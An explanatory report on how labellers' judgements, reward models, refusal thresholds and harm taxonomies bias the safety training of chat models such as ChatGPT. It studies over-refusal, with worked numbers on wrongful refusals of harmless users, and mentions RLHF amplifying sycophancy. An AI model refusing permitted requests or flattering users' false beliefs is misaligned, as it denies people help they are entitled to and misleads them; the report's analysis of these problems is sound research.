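# How human feedback and annotation bias a chat model trained to be safer

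## How human judgement enters a chat model's safety training

A chat model is a language model that its developer has adapted for conversation. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes two stages of training. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet, and picks up grammar, facts and some of its writers' prejudices. During fine-tuning, the company trains the model further on a narrower dataset that people have written or rated under its guidelines. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning meant to keep the model from producing harmful text or helping someone do harm.

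No guideline can cover every request, so OpenAI outlines a few categories, asks reviewers to rate possible answers to a range of example prompts, and relies on the model to generalise from the ratings. A limited number of human judgements therefore shapes replies to prompts that no reviewer read, and if the judgements lean in one direction, the replies probably will too. OpenAI called any biases that emerge this way "bugs, not features". That is a fair statement of intent, but a bug is a departure from a specification, and the specification here could be the company's policy, the law, or the views of ChatGPT's users.

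### Harm labels and preference comparisons

The people companies pay to make these judgements are called annotators, raters or reviewers, and OpenAI also calls them trainers. This report uses "labeller" for all of them. Their work enters a chat model's training in two ways.

One way human judgement enters safety training is through harm labels. A labeller reads a text and marks which kinds of harm it contains, if any, using a taxonomy, a list of defined harm categories. The developer uses thousands of these labels to train a moderation classifier, a model that scores any new text for each category. A text that scores above a chosen threshold counts as harmful. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's classifier and gives three uses for it: "moderating, evaluating, and guiding" models. For moderation, the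 classifier runs outside the chat model and flags or blocks text. For evaluation, engineers use it to count harmful replies when they judge a new version of the chat model. Only guiding changes the chat model itself, because the scores then influence training. The paper names this use but doesn't describe a training run of that kind.

Classifiers can also shape a chat model by removing material from its training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers a model released that September, lists model-based classifiers among the tools that may screen out illegal material.

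OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier never receives the written policy. It is trained on examples that people labelled under the policy, and it infers the rule from what the harmful examples have in common. Scattered labelling mistakes make the learned rule slightly less precise, but consistent ones bias the classifier because it learns them as part of the rule.

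Human judgement also shapes the chat model's behaviour directly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern with InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, meaning good answers for the model to imitate, and the team used these to fine-tune GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. For a second set of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six preference comparisons, each a judgement that one answer is better than another, and a ranking of nine yields 36. OpenAI (2022) used the same methods for ChatGPT, with slight changes in how it collected the data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies that the model had generated.

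### From comparisons to a reward

To use the comparisons, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. The standard assumption is that the scores of two answers fix how likely a labeller is to prefer one of them:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

In the Bradley-Terry model, named after a 1952 paper, the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance of being preferred if the gap is 1, and an 88% chance if it is 2.

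For each comparison, the training program computes the probability that the formula assigns to the answer the labeller chose, then adjusts the reward model to raise that probability. Strictly, it minimises the negative logarithm of the probability, averaged over all pairs. Suppose labellers prefer a flat refusal to a careful answer in 60 of every 100 comparisons. The fit then settles on a reward gap of about 0.41 in favour of refusing, since ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The procedure cannot distinguish whether refusing is better or these labellers just like refusals.

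The next stage is reinforcement learning, which gives reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) its name. The chat model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the chat model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work from the ideal solution to this trade-off, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the training pushes towards higher scores.

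If the model in the refusal example starts out equally likely to refuse and to answer, that expression gives a refusal rate of 60% at β = 1, which matches the labellers, 88% at β = 5, and 98% at β = 10. At the higher values, a modest preference among labellers becomes near-uniform behaviour that none of them asked for. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in any product. Real training only approximates the ideal, and the effect fades when the starting model already gives the same kind of answer almost every time, because it produces few other answers to reweight.

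Shapira and colleagues wrote about sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with a user's false beliefs, but their algebra applies to any trait that the reward favours. One such trait was ChatGPT's wordiness at launch, which OpenAI attributed to over-optimisation and to trainers who "prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive".

### ChatGPT's safety layers and the gaps in the record

At launch, ChatGPT had two layers of protection. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model to refuse some requests, and a separate moderation classifier warned users about certain kinds of unsafe content or blocked it. Outside developers could use the same classifier through the Moderation API. OpenAI expected it to miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content.

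The filter that ChatGPT uses differs slightly from the public classifier that outsiders can test. In its *DSA Transparency Report*, which covers most of 2024 and was written to comply with the European Union's Digital Services Act, OpenAI disclosed that it applies a "specially trained version" of the public classifier to shared ChatGPT conversations and to GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that users customize. Human raters periodically review the output. The report does not describe the special training.

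Later training relies more on written rules. By early 2023 OpenAI was already building on rule-based rewards, in which written rules supply part of the training score. Its reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, now learn the company's safety policies directly and reason about them. OpenAI calls this method deliberative alignment. An internal tool called Safety Reasoner applies the same idea outside the chat model by taking a policy and a text and returning a judgement. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers of the older type pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner then reviews it. OpenAI counts this among the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent.

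Policies have not fully replaced labellers. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts, so the experts' leanings can pass into it much as labellers' leanings pass into a reward model. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, the openly released counterpart of Safety Reasoner, when that model reasons from the policy alone.

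Less information is public about recent models. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that reasoning helps the model follow the company's guidelines and policies, but does not mention labellers. In its training summary for the same model, OpenAI discloses that "OpenAI and our vendors create data" for a wide variety of tasks, and lists safety among the purposes of its machine-generated data. The summary does not give the number of labellers, their instructions, the number of preference comparisons or the weight of human judgements relative to machine-made ones. The most detailed evidence on how OpenAI's labellers shaped its models therefore dates from 2022 and 2023, and applying it to a 2026 model is extrapolation.

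### A label is biased only against a standard

Systematic bias is error in the same direction across many judgements. Errors can only be identified against a reference standard, the set of judgements that counts as right. That standard might be what a stated population would say, what a written policy prescribes, or what a law forbids, and these often disagree.

Markov and colleagues note that under OpenAI's taxonomy the correct label for "I will kill you" is violence, though the same words may be unobjectionable in fiction. A labeller who marks a line of dialogue from a crime novel as violent has therefore followed the taxonomy, but the label is a mistake if the standard is what readers of crime novels think. In that case, every labeller who follows the taxonomy carefully will make the same mistake.

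OpenAI's internal checks use the company's own interpretation of its policy as the standard. Its auditors relabel a sample of texts, and the team scores the labellers against the auditors' labels. Similarly, the main safety measure in the GPT-6 Astra card is the share of responses that OpenAI's policies do not prohibit. These checks can catch careless labellers and badly behaved models, but they cannot show whether people outside OpenAI would consider the policy one-sided.

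A change of labelling standard may even reverse which of two classifiers scores higher. Markov and colleagues compared their classifier with Perspective API, Jigsaw's tool for scoring toxic comments, using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a classifier finds rare harmful texts without raising false alarms. On a test set labelled under OpenAI's taxonomy, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.74 for violence and Perspective 0.52. On Jigsaw's own test comments, Perspective scored 0.75 for threats and OpenAI's classifier 0.61. The categories match only roughly and the texts also differ, so the labels cannot fully explain the reversal. Still, the team concluded that training and test labels need to share a taxonomy.

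There may also be no single correct standard for raters to apply. *Large language model alignment “bias” and cultural consensus theory*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, contrasts two ways of modelling raters. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene assumed that every item has one hidden true value, and estimated each rater's accuracy and bias from the pattern of ratings. Cultural consensus theory, developed in anthropology in 1986, allows for several groups of raters, each with its own consensus. Whether a joke about a religion is harmful may have no single true answer, unlike whether a patient smokes. A statistical model that assumes there is one will tend to treat the minority's view as error.

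### Why more labels can entrench an error

Random error has no consistent direction. One labeller misreads a sentence or clicks the wrong box, another errs the opposite way, and averaging many judgements cancels most of the error. Averaging does not remove systematic bias, which shifts judgements in the same direction.

Suppose 40% of the reference population would call a comment harmful, but 60% of the labeller pool would. If the standard is the population's majority view, the right label is "not harmful". The developer draws labellers at random from the pool, has them judge independently, and uses the majority's label.

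| Number of labellers | "Harmful" wins, voters from the labeller pool | "Harmful" wins, voters from the reference population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A single labeller wrongly calls the comment "harmful" 60% of the time, and a panel of 101 does so 98% of the time. Paying for more labellers makes the wrong label almost certain, and a second panel from the same pool would almost always confirm it. But if the standard is the company's written policy, and that policy forbids the comment, "harmful" is correct and the same votes make the large panel almost always right.

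Recording the share of "harmful" votes instead of the majority label does not remove the problem. With 101 labellers, the estimated share is 60%, give or take about 5 percentage points, while the true share in the population is 40%. The expected squared error is b² + p(1 − p)/n, where b is the pool's lean relative to the population (0.2), p is the pool's share (0.6) and n is the number of labellers. The error falls from 0.28 with one labeller to 0.042 with 101, but adding more labellers cannot bring it below 0.04.

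Ouyang and colleagues collected only one label per item for most InstructGPT comparisons because of the cost. This doesn't avoid pooling labellers' judgements, because the pooling then happens inside the model. If labellers have marked 60% of a large group of similar comments as harmful, a well-calibrated classifier will score each one at around 0.6, and a threshold of 0.5 will flag them all.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same reasoning to working conditions. If labellers' moods vary around a stable preference, averaging will reduce the effect. If distressing work pushes many of them in one direction for a long time, the shift can remain in the aggregated labels even though each labeller judges alone. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but reports no findings about any real workforce. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine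 Preferences* (2026) likewise argues that some inconsistencies in feedback depend on the conditions under which people give it, and considers the objection that statistical models with separate parameters for each annotator could account for them. Such models help when labellers differ from one another, but a bias shared by the whole pool can't be detected from the labels alone, so a developer needs judgements from outside the pool.

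Comparing labellers within one project can miss biases they all share, as the InstructGPT data illustrate. Labellers agreed about 73% of the time. OpenAI also divided them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups in their training data. The small gap is good evidence that the reward models learned more than individual labellers' quirks. But all five groups were hired through the same process and worked under OpenAI's instructions, so a preference they all shared would leave both accuracy figures high.

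A shared bias of this kind can come from the company's definition of harm, from the categories into which it divides harm, or from the labellers' judgement in applying them. The company first decides which texts count as harmful, then draws up the categories. After that, it hires labellers, writes their instructions, checks their work, selects examples, merges the labels, trains the models and audits the result. Each step takes the earlier ones as given, so an auditor who compares labels with the written policy can catch a labeller who misread it, but will pass every label that correctly applies a policy that is too broad or too narrow.

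## Deciding what counts as harmful

Before hiring labellers, a developer has to decide which harms its rules cover and whose laws or norms set the boundary. It also has to decide whether the model should refuse, partly answer, or comply with requests close to that boundary. OpenAI has been publishing its decisions since 2023, and has revised them so much that a label correct in 2022 may be wrong now.

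### The reviewer guidelines of July 2022

In February 2023, after weeks of complaints about ChatGPT's politics, OpenAI released part of the instructions it had given to the reviewers who rated the model's answers. The document was dated July 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, though *‘I can’t answer that’* (Kopytoff, 2023) reported that OpenAI had updated it in December. OpenAI did not release the rest, and CIO Dive, a trade publication, quoted the company's concern about users "gaming" its systems.

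As Kopytoff describes the guidelines, ChatGPT should decline requests for content that promotes hate based on a protected characteristic or glorifies violence. A separate part covered "culture war" topics such as abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights. ChatGPT was allowed to write an argument for using more fossil fuels. It was not allowed to argue for genocide or terrorist attacks in its own voice, but it could describe the arguments of historical people and movements.

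Someone at OpenAI had to decide that fossil fuels are open to argument and terrorism isn't. Few people would object to either decision, but many subjects fall between the two, and reviewers who follow the guidelines reproduce OpenAI's view of where each one belongs. In the post that accompanied the guidelines, OpenAI stressed that reviewers should not favour any political group. It also conceded that ChatGPT was wrongly refusing some requests and answering others it should have refused. OpenAI described leftover biases as "bugs, not features", but this doesn't address a user's objection to the guidelines themselves.

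### Whose law sets the line

OpenAI's moderation classifier shows how one country's law can end up in a global product. Its taxonomy has a subcategory for depictions of sexual activities that could be illegal in real life, and Markov and colleagues explained in a footnote that this "mapped most closely to what's illegal in USA". If an act is lawful in the US but a crime where the user lives, every labeller who applies the taxonomy correctly will make the same error under local law, which is to leave depictions of that act out of the subcategory. The team warned that what counts as undesired varies by use, user and region.

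Even within the US, a rule that a company describes as complying with the law can forbid more than the law does. In May 2024 OpenAI published the first Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed compliance with applicable laws among the rules, and the rule itself barred the assistant from promoting, facilitating or engaging in illegal activity. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, objected that American law doesn't require this. Explaining in general terms how to commit a crime is by default protected speech there, provided the speaker doesn't direct or incite anyone to do it. Mowshowitz could see why OpenAI would refuse to give tips on getting away with shoplifting, but attributed that to social norms and the company's image. The distinction matters to an auditor because a lawyer can check a label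 against a statute, but only OpenAI can say what would embarrass it.

In the October 2025 edition of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) accepted that the applicable law may depend on where the developer and the user are. If local law forces the model to leave out something the Spec would otherwise allow, the model must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. The right answer to a prompt can therefore differ between countries, and a training set with one label per text cannot record these differences.

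### A boundary that keeps moving

OpenAI intended the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024) as guidelines for researchers and for the labellers who create RLHF data, and based parts of it on documentation already in use for that purpose. The 2024 rules flatly banned content that is not safe for work. The following February, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a stronger commitment to "intellectual freedom", with guardrails against real harm.

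By October 2025 the Spec divided content into tiers. The model may never produce sexual content involving minors. It must also withhold restricted content, such as detailed weapons instructions or private personal data, unless the user supplies the material and wants it translated, summarised or otherwise transformed. A looser tier covers sensitive content such as erotica and extreme gore, which the model may produce in suitable scientific, historical, news or artistic contexts.

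Similar requests can call for different responses. In one of the Spec's examples, a user wants a classified ad for a roommate in Brooklyn that says "no white people", and the model should write the ad without that exclusion. In another, the user wants the ad to say "no parents", and the model should include it. A labeller who thinks both exclusions are unfair, or that neither is, has to set that opinion aside.

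What counts as harmful now also depends on the user's age. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a December 2025 revision added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model refuses, among other things, sexualised or violent immersive role-play. The August 2026 revision clarified how the model should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, but the notes list no new kind of forbidden content.

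Revising a harm policy changes the standard against which existing labels are judged. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI's earlier policy on wrongdoing required the model to refuse any prompt that sought, or too closely resembled, "advice or instructions". They consider this appropriate for early models that could not reason about nuance. The newer policy judges an answer by whether it would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. It permits, for example, a broad overview of common car theft methods.

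When a developer relaxes its policy on what a model should refuse, some old labels become wrong. For example, a labeller who marked a question about car thieves as one to refuse was right under the old policy, but the new policy allows an answer. These errors all favour refusal, so a developer that reuses the old data without relabelling it will train the new model to be more cautious than its policy requires.

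### How the cost of errors sets the threshold

Even a policy that defines harm perfectly leaves open what to do about doubtful cases. Suppose a classifier gives a prompt a probability p of being harmful. Refusing the prompt is a mistake if it is harmless, so the expected cost of refusing is (1 − p) × C_false alarm. Answering is a mistake if the prompt is harmful, so the expected cost of answering is p × C_miss. Refusing is cheaper when

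(1 − p) × C_false alarm < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

If the developer judges a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for refusing is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, so the model will refuse a prompt that is 89% likely to be harmless. The threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad and 0.01 if a miss is 99 times as bad. Developers can't get this ratio from labels, because it depends on how much worse they think it is to, say, answer one request for help with a bomb than to turn away one chemistry student. A developer who keeps the software's default threshold of 0.5 has also made a value judgement, that the two errors are equally bad.

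An example with invented numbers shows the effect on ordinary users. It assumes 10,000 prompts, training labels that are all correct, and a classifier whose probabilities are accurate.

| Prompts | Probability of harm | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.02 | 180 | 8,820 |
| 800 | 0.2 | 160 | 640 |
| 200 | 0.7 | 140 | 60 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model refuses only the 200 prompts in the bottom row, 60 of which are harmless, and answers 340 harmful prompts. With a threshold of 0.1, it also refuses the 800 prompts in the middle row, so in total it refuses 700 harmless prompts and answers 180 harmful ones. If answering a harmful prompt is nine times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the weighted error total falls from 3,120 to 2,320, so the lower threshold is better. Someone who thought the two errors equally bad would compare 400 errors with 880 and choose the higher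 threshold.

The 700 refusals are over-refusals, meaning refusals of requests that the policy allows, and none comes from a labelling mistake. Four out of five prompts in the middle row are harmless, but their wording doesn't distinguish them from the fifth, so better labels wouldn't help. If the middle row consists mostly of questions about viruses and computer security, people with an innocent interest in those subjects receive 640 of the 700 wrongful refusals, even though the same threshold applies to everyone.

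OpenAI describes in words, in its Model Spec, how it weighs different errors. For example, when two of the Spec's top-level principles conflict, the model "should default to inaction", which amounts to treating a wrong action as worse than a wrong refusal.

### Partial answers in place of refusals

The calculation so far allows only two responses. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, adds a third, a partial answer. To show why it is needed, Yuan and colleagues compare two prompts that ask for the same electrical details for igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered the technical-sounding version and flatly refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. Given the technical version, GPT-5 withheld the figures, pointed to fireworks standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a circuit template without numbers.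 *ALTSTEER* describes a similar shift in wider research, from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

The developers first fine-tune the model on examples in which it consults the written policy and then answers directly, gives high-level guidance, or declines with a reason and an alternative. They then use reinforcement learning, in which reward models score each answer for safety (s) and helpfulness (h), both between 0 and 1, and the reward is h × s. Full instructions for a bomb get a reward of 0 however helpful they are, because s is 0. If a flat refusal has s = 1 and h = 0.1, its reward is 0.1, while an equally safe overview with h = 0.6 gets 0.6.

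The written policy affects the reward through s. If the policy treated that same overview as a serious violation and s fell to 0.1, the overview would earn 0.06, and the model would learn to refuse instead. (The scores are invented, but the formula is OpenAI's.) Safe-completion training changes how the model responds to requests near the policy's line between harmful and acceptable, but if that line is one-sided, the model will learn the bias as readily as it would from refusal training.

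Allowing partial answers also changes the thresholds. Suppose a partial answer carries a penalty of 0.3 when the user is harmless and 0.9 when the user is not, on the scale where a wrongful refusal carries a penalty of 1 and a full answer to a harmful prompt carries 9. The policy with the lowest expected penalty is then to answer fully when p is below about 0.04, answer in part up to about 0.44, and refuse above that. The 640 harmless users in the middle row of the table now get at least a partial answer. But a prompt with a p of 0.08, which would have received a full answer under the two-option rule, now gets only a partial one. This leaves some harmless users worse off, such as the honest fireworks technician, whom o3 served better.

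### Evidence on over-refusal

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model resembling OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, a less controlled comparison because they differ in many other ways. The tests used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from anonymised ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. A reasoning model graded every answer as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

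In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training raised helpfulness by a small but significant amount on benign prompts and on dual-use prompts, whose intent is unclear. It raised helpfulness by more than a point on malicious prompts. Some of that larger gain comes from the scale, which scores a flat refusal as 1 and an answer that adds safety education or suitable alternatives as 2 or 3. The benign prompts matter most for over-refusal, but an average helpfulness score doesn't show how often either version of the model refused them.

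A second test used 620 prompts related to biological risk. To measure over-refusal, the team included some that only looked dangerous. In the controlled comparison, helpfulness rose by roughly half a point and safety stayed level. This is reasonable evidence that the refusal-trained version had been withholding help it could safely have given.

OpenAI also had three to five reviewers judge each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers did not see the company's policy, so their own sense of harm was the reference standard.

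| Comparison | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: safe-completion vs refusal training | 90% vs 87% | 53% vs 30% |
| Products: GPT-5 Thinking vs o3 | 90% vs 85% | 56% vs 32% |

These reviewers agreed with the automated grader, so the gains are less likely to be an artefact of OpenAI's own definitions. But OpenAI recruited the reviewers for their strong record on knowledge-worker tasks, and people with other backgrounds might judge differently.

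The paper sorts its results by intent and type of harm, so they do not show whether some groups of users are wrongly refused more often than others. Most dual-use prompts concern illicit behaviour, a category that includes biology and cybersecurity, so wrongful refusals are probably concentrated there.

### Asking the public where the line should be

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) compared the company's Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the US, and all had to read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI had picked because people might reasonably disagree about the ideal response. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec.

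On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of answers, as its mention of "pairwise preferences" suggests, random rankings would have agreed with participants about 50% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

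The 80% agreement probably somewhat overstates how well the Spec matches participants' preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, so part of the agreement may come from that training rather than the Spec's text. The figure also depends on which prompts OpenAI chose. Participants ranked the answers to each prompt against each other, but they did not have to weigh one principle against another, such as a preference for fewer limits on erotica against child safety.

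OpenAI used the public's views as evidence about what should count as harmful, but made the decision itself. It turned the disagreements into proposed changes and reviewed them internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest. The September 2025 edition of the Spec included improvements from this process. OpenAI had warned that it was less likely to accept changes to the highest-ranking rules, which include most of the hard limits on harmful content. It did not take the final proposals back to the participants.

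### Political bias or unavoidable policy

Critics saw political bias in these decisions from the start. Guynn (2023) reported in *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* that ChatGPT had refused to write a poem about Donald Trump's "positive attributes" but wrote one calling Joe Biden "a leader with a heart so true". Elon Musk called this a serious concern. In the Manhattan Institute report *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado (2023) listed designers' conscious or unconscious decisions among the possible sources of such bias.

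OpenAI gave its fullest reply three years later in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company argues that deciding what is "helpful and safe" is "inherently value-laden" and that a more intelligent model would not remove the need to choose. It presents the Spec as a public target that lets people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature".

Neither position can be tested until someone names a reference standard. Under OpenAI's own rule against favouring a political group, praising one president and refusing to praise another is a bug, whatever one thinks of the two men. The poem is weak evidence, because the two requests were worded differently and a single pair of replies can't show whether the model leans one way or the replies differed by chance. Repeated trials with matched requests could settle the matter, and both sides would have reason to accept the result.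 OpenAI now has a test suite for this general kind of question, built to measure how well models follow the Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*).

A complaint that the rule itself is biased needs a standard from outside the company. "Biased against conservatives" could mean that the rule departs from the views of the average American voter, from equal treatment of the two parties, or from what US law lets people say. A ban on demeaning protected groups might meet one of these standards and fail another, so no one can check the complaint until the critic says which standard they mean.

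OpenAI is right that someone has to decide what counts as harmful, since even a model that answered everything would be following a policy. But that doesn't show that OpenAI's choice was even-handed, and the Spec can't be the standard for judging itself. The February 2025 edition also lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its aims (OpenAI, 2025), which could lead the company to favor whichever complaints are loudest.

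The public-input study comes closest to an outside test of the policy. Participants' judgments broadly agreed with the policy, which suggests that the policy as a whole is not far from public opinion, at least among English readers like those in the sample. The disagreements over political content are where a critic would expect to find bias, but an agreement rate doesn't show which side the policy favours, if any. To show that, a critic would need to know whether left-leaning or right-leaning participants disagreed with it more. OpenAI described the participants as varied in age, gender, race, education and AI use, but did not mention their politics.

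## Drawing the categories of harm

The way a developer divides harm into categories can introduce bias, even if the developer and its critics agree on which texts are harmful and the labellers never make a mistake. Whoever runs a moderation classifier can set a different threshold and response for each category, so two equally harmful texts may be treated differently just because they fall into different categories.

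### OpenAI's categories in 2022 and 2026

OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy had five top-level categories. Markov and colleagues divided three of them by severity and added permitted subclasses for harmless texts that touch on the subject.

| Category | Harmful, worst first | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Content involving minors; acts that could be illegal; other erotica | Non-erotic or contextual material, such as sex education |
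| Hateful | Threats or calls for violence; derogatory stereotypes | Neutral mentions of a group; hate speech quoted for commentary |
| Violence | Extremely graphic violence; threats or support for violence | Neutral depictions in context |
| Self-harm | Graphic description or support | None |
| Harassment | Content that may torment or annoy real people | None |

The classifier gives only eight scores, one for each top-level category and one each for the worst subclass of sexual, hateful and violent content. Erotica and depictions of illegal sexual acts count towards the same score, so a developer can't allow erotica and block the illegal acts by adjusting thresholds. Some categories also lack a subclass for permitted content. A historian who quotes a racist speech to criticise it is within the rules, but a former patient who graphically describes past self-injury as a warning gets the same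 label as someone who encourages it.

Markov and colleagues say that subcategories can greatly reduce disagreement between labellers, though they give no figures. This is probably because a labeller who hesitates over a quoted slur can look for the subclass that describes it, instead of deciding whether it is "hateful" in general. But agreement could be just as high if OpenAI had classed quoted slurs as harmful. When language models do the labelling, exceptions may even make the labels less consistent. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), models were fairly consistent over three runs, but generally less so when the definition of hate speech contained exceptions.

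OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists 13 categories for the Moderation API. Hate and harassment each have a threatening version. A new category, illicit, covers advice on wrongdoing and has a violent version. Self-harm has separate categories for stated intentions and for instructions. Sexual content involving minors and graphic violence also have their own categories.

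The published definitions contain fewer exceptions than the 2022 taxonomy. The sexual content category still excludes sex education, but the violence category covers anything that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", with no exception for neutral reports. OpenAI may have kept such exceptions in its labellers' instructions, which the document does not include. The model scores images for only six of the 13 categories, and hate is not among them, so a racist cartoon gets no hate score.

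### Hate, harassment and the protected list

The 2026 definition of hate covers abuse based on eight attributes: race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status and caste. Hateful content about any other group, such as chess players (OpenAI's example), is harassment. A labeller who marked "chess players are stupid" as hate would therefore be making a mistake, even though "Catholics are stupid" is the same insult and does count as hate.

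There are good reasons for such a list, since anti-discrimination laws use similar ones and religious and ethnic minorities face violence that chess players do not. But the list leaves out age, homelessness and political views, so abuse of pensioners or Republicans falls into the same category as abuse of chess players. These labels are correct under OpenAI's policy, but they are biased if the standard is that equal insults deserve equal labels.

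The distinction matters if a developer blocks hate but only warns users about harassment, and it can matter even if the developer blocks both at the same threshold. OpenAI defines harassment as harassing language towards "any target", so an insult to Catholics can count as both hate and harassment, which gives the classifier two chances to catch it. Suppose each score misses 20% of the relevant insults. If the misses were independent, both scores would miss only 4% of the insults to Catholics, while the harassment score would miss 20% of the insults to chess players. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, so the gap would be smaller, but the classifier would still catch a larger share of the insults to listed groups.

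The list also affects what the classifier learns. When two insults differ only in the group they name, and only one is labeled as hate, the classifier can tell them apart only by the group's name. It therefore has to treat words such as "Catholic" as partial evidence of hate. If it gives these words too much weight, it will flag harmless sentences about Catholics.

### Context, overlap and missing categories

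How much context matters depends on the criterion behind a category. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) uses three policies with different criteria. Under the first, content is unsafe if the sensitive material is explicit, severe or dominant; under the second, if the author endorses or encourages the behaviour; and under the third, if the text gives practical guidance. A bloody murder scene in a crime novel is unsafe under the first policy but safe under the other two, provided the author doesn't endorse the murder and the method is vague.

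OpenAI's violence category combines depiction with support, so a threat in fiction still counts as violence. A publisher who sees a high violence score can't tell whether a manuscript describes a killing or calls for one. Separate labels for depiction and support would help. The sample spam policy in OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) has one label for spam in the text and another for a request to produce spam. The policy rates "Promote crypto fast to random people" lowest as a text and second-highest as a request.

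When harm categories overlap and labellers may choose only one, a classifier can miss comments that all the labellers agree are harmful. Suppose 100 comments each threaten a religious group, and the rules allow labelling them as either violence or hate. The labellers mark 55 as violence and 45 as hate. A well-calibrated classifier will then score similar comments at about 0.55 for violence and 0.45 for hate. If the threshold for each category is 0.6, it will flag none of them, although it would score them close to 1 on a single combined category. OpenAI's classifier avoids this problem because a text can carry several labels and each category has its own output.

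Another solution is to merge the categories. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined nine safety datasets and merged hate speech with discrimination because the two often occur together. Labellers no longer have to choose between them, but a slur and a landlord's refusal to rent to immigrants now share a label. Converting the old labels directly to the new categories introduced mismatches, so the team relabelled the whole collection, starting with a vote among several language models.

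A missing category is hard to notice because labellers who follow the taxonomy mark harmful text that fits no category as harmless, and the classifier learns to let similar texts through. OpenAI's tests in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) include extremism and personal data, neither of which is among the 13 public categories. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a moderation model with top-level categories for politically sensitive content and animal abuse. The 14 categories in *GLiGuard* (2026) include "Other", for emerging harms. Labellers can put unexpected texts there, but those texts may have too little in common for a classifier to learn from.

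Gaps in the taxonomy matter even more when a language model writes the training examples, because the developer uses the taxonomy to tell the model what to write. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that a broad instruction produces a few typical cases, while subcategories make the model cover more forms of each harm.

### Three sentences under three taxonomies

The categories in Llama Guard 3, Meta's moderation model, differ considerably from OpenAI's. The version for images and text has 13 categories, which are listed in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) and based on a hazard taxonomy by the industry consortium MLCommons. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), several leading laboratories use the MLCommons taxonomy as a reference point, but many organisations still rely on their own definitions.

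| Sentence | OpenAI, 2022 | OpenAI, 2026 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To shoplift a shirt, hide it under your coat." | No category | Illicit | Non-violent crimes |
| "A shell killed four soldiers at the front." | Permitted depiction of violence | Violence | No category, if the attack was lawful |
| "Put your whole pension into one company's shares." | No category | No category | Specialised advice |

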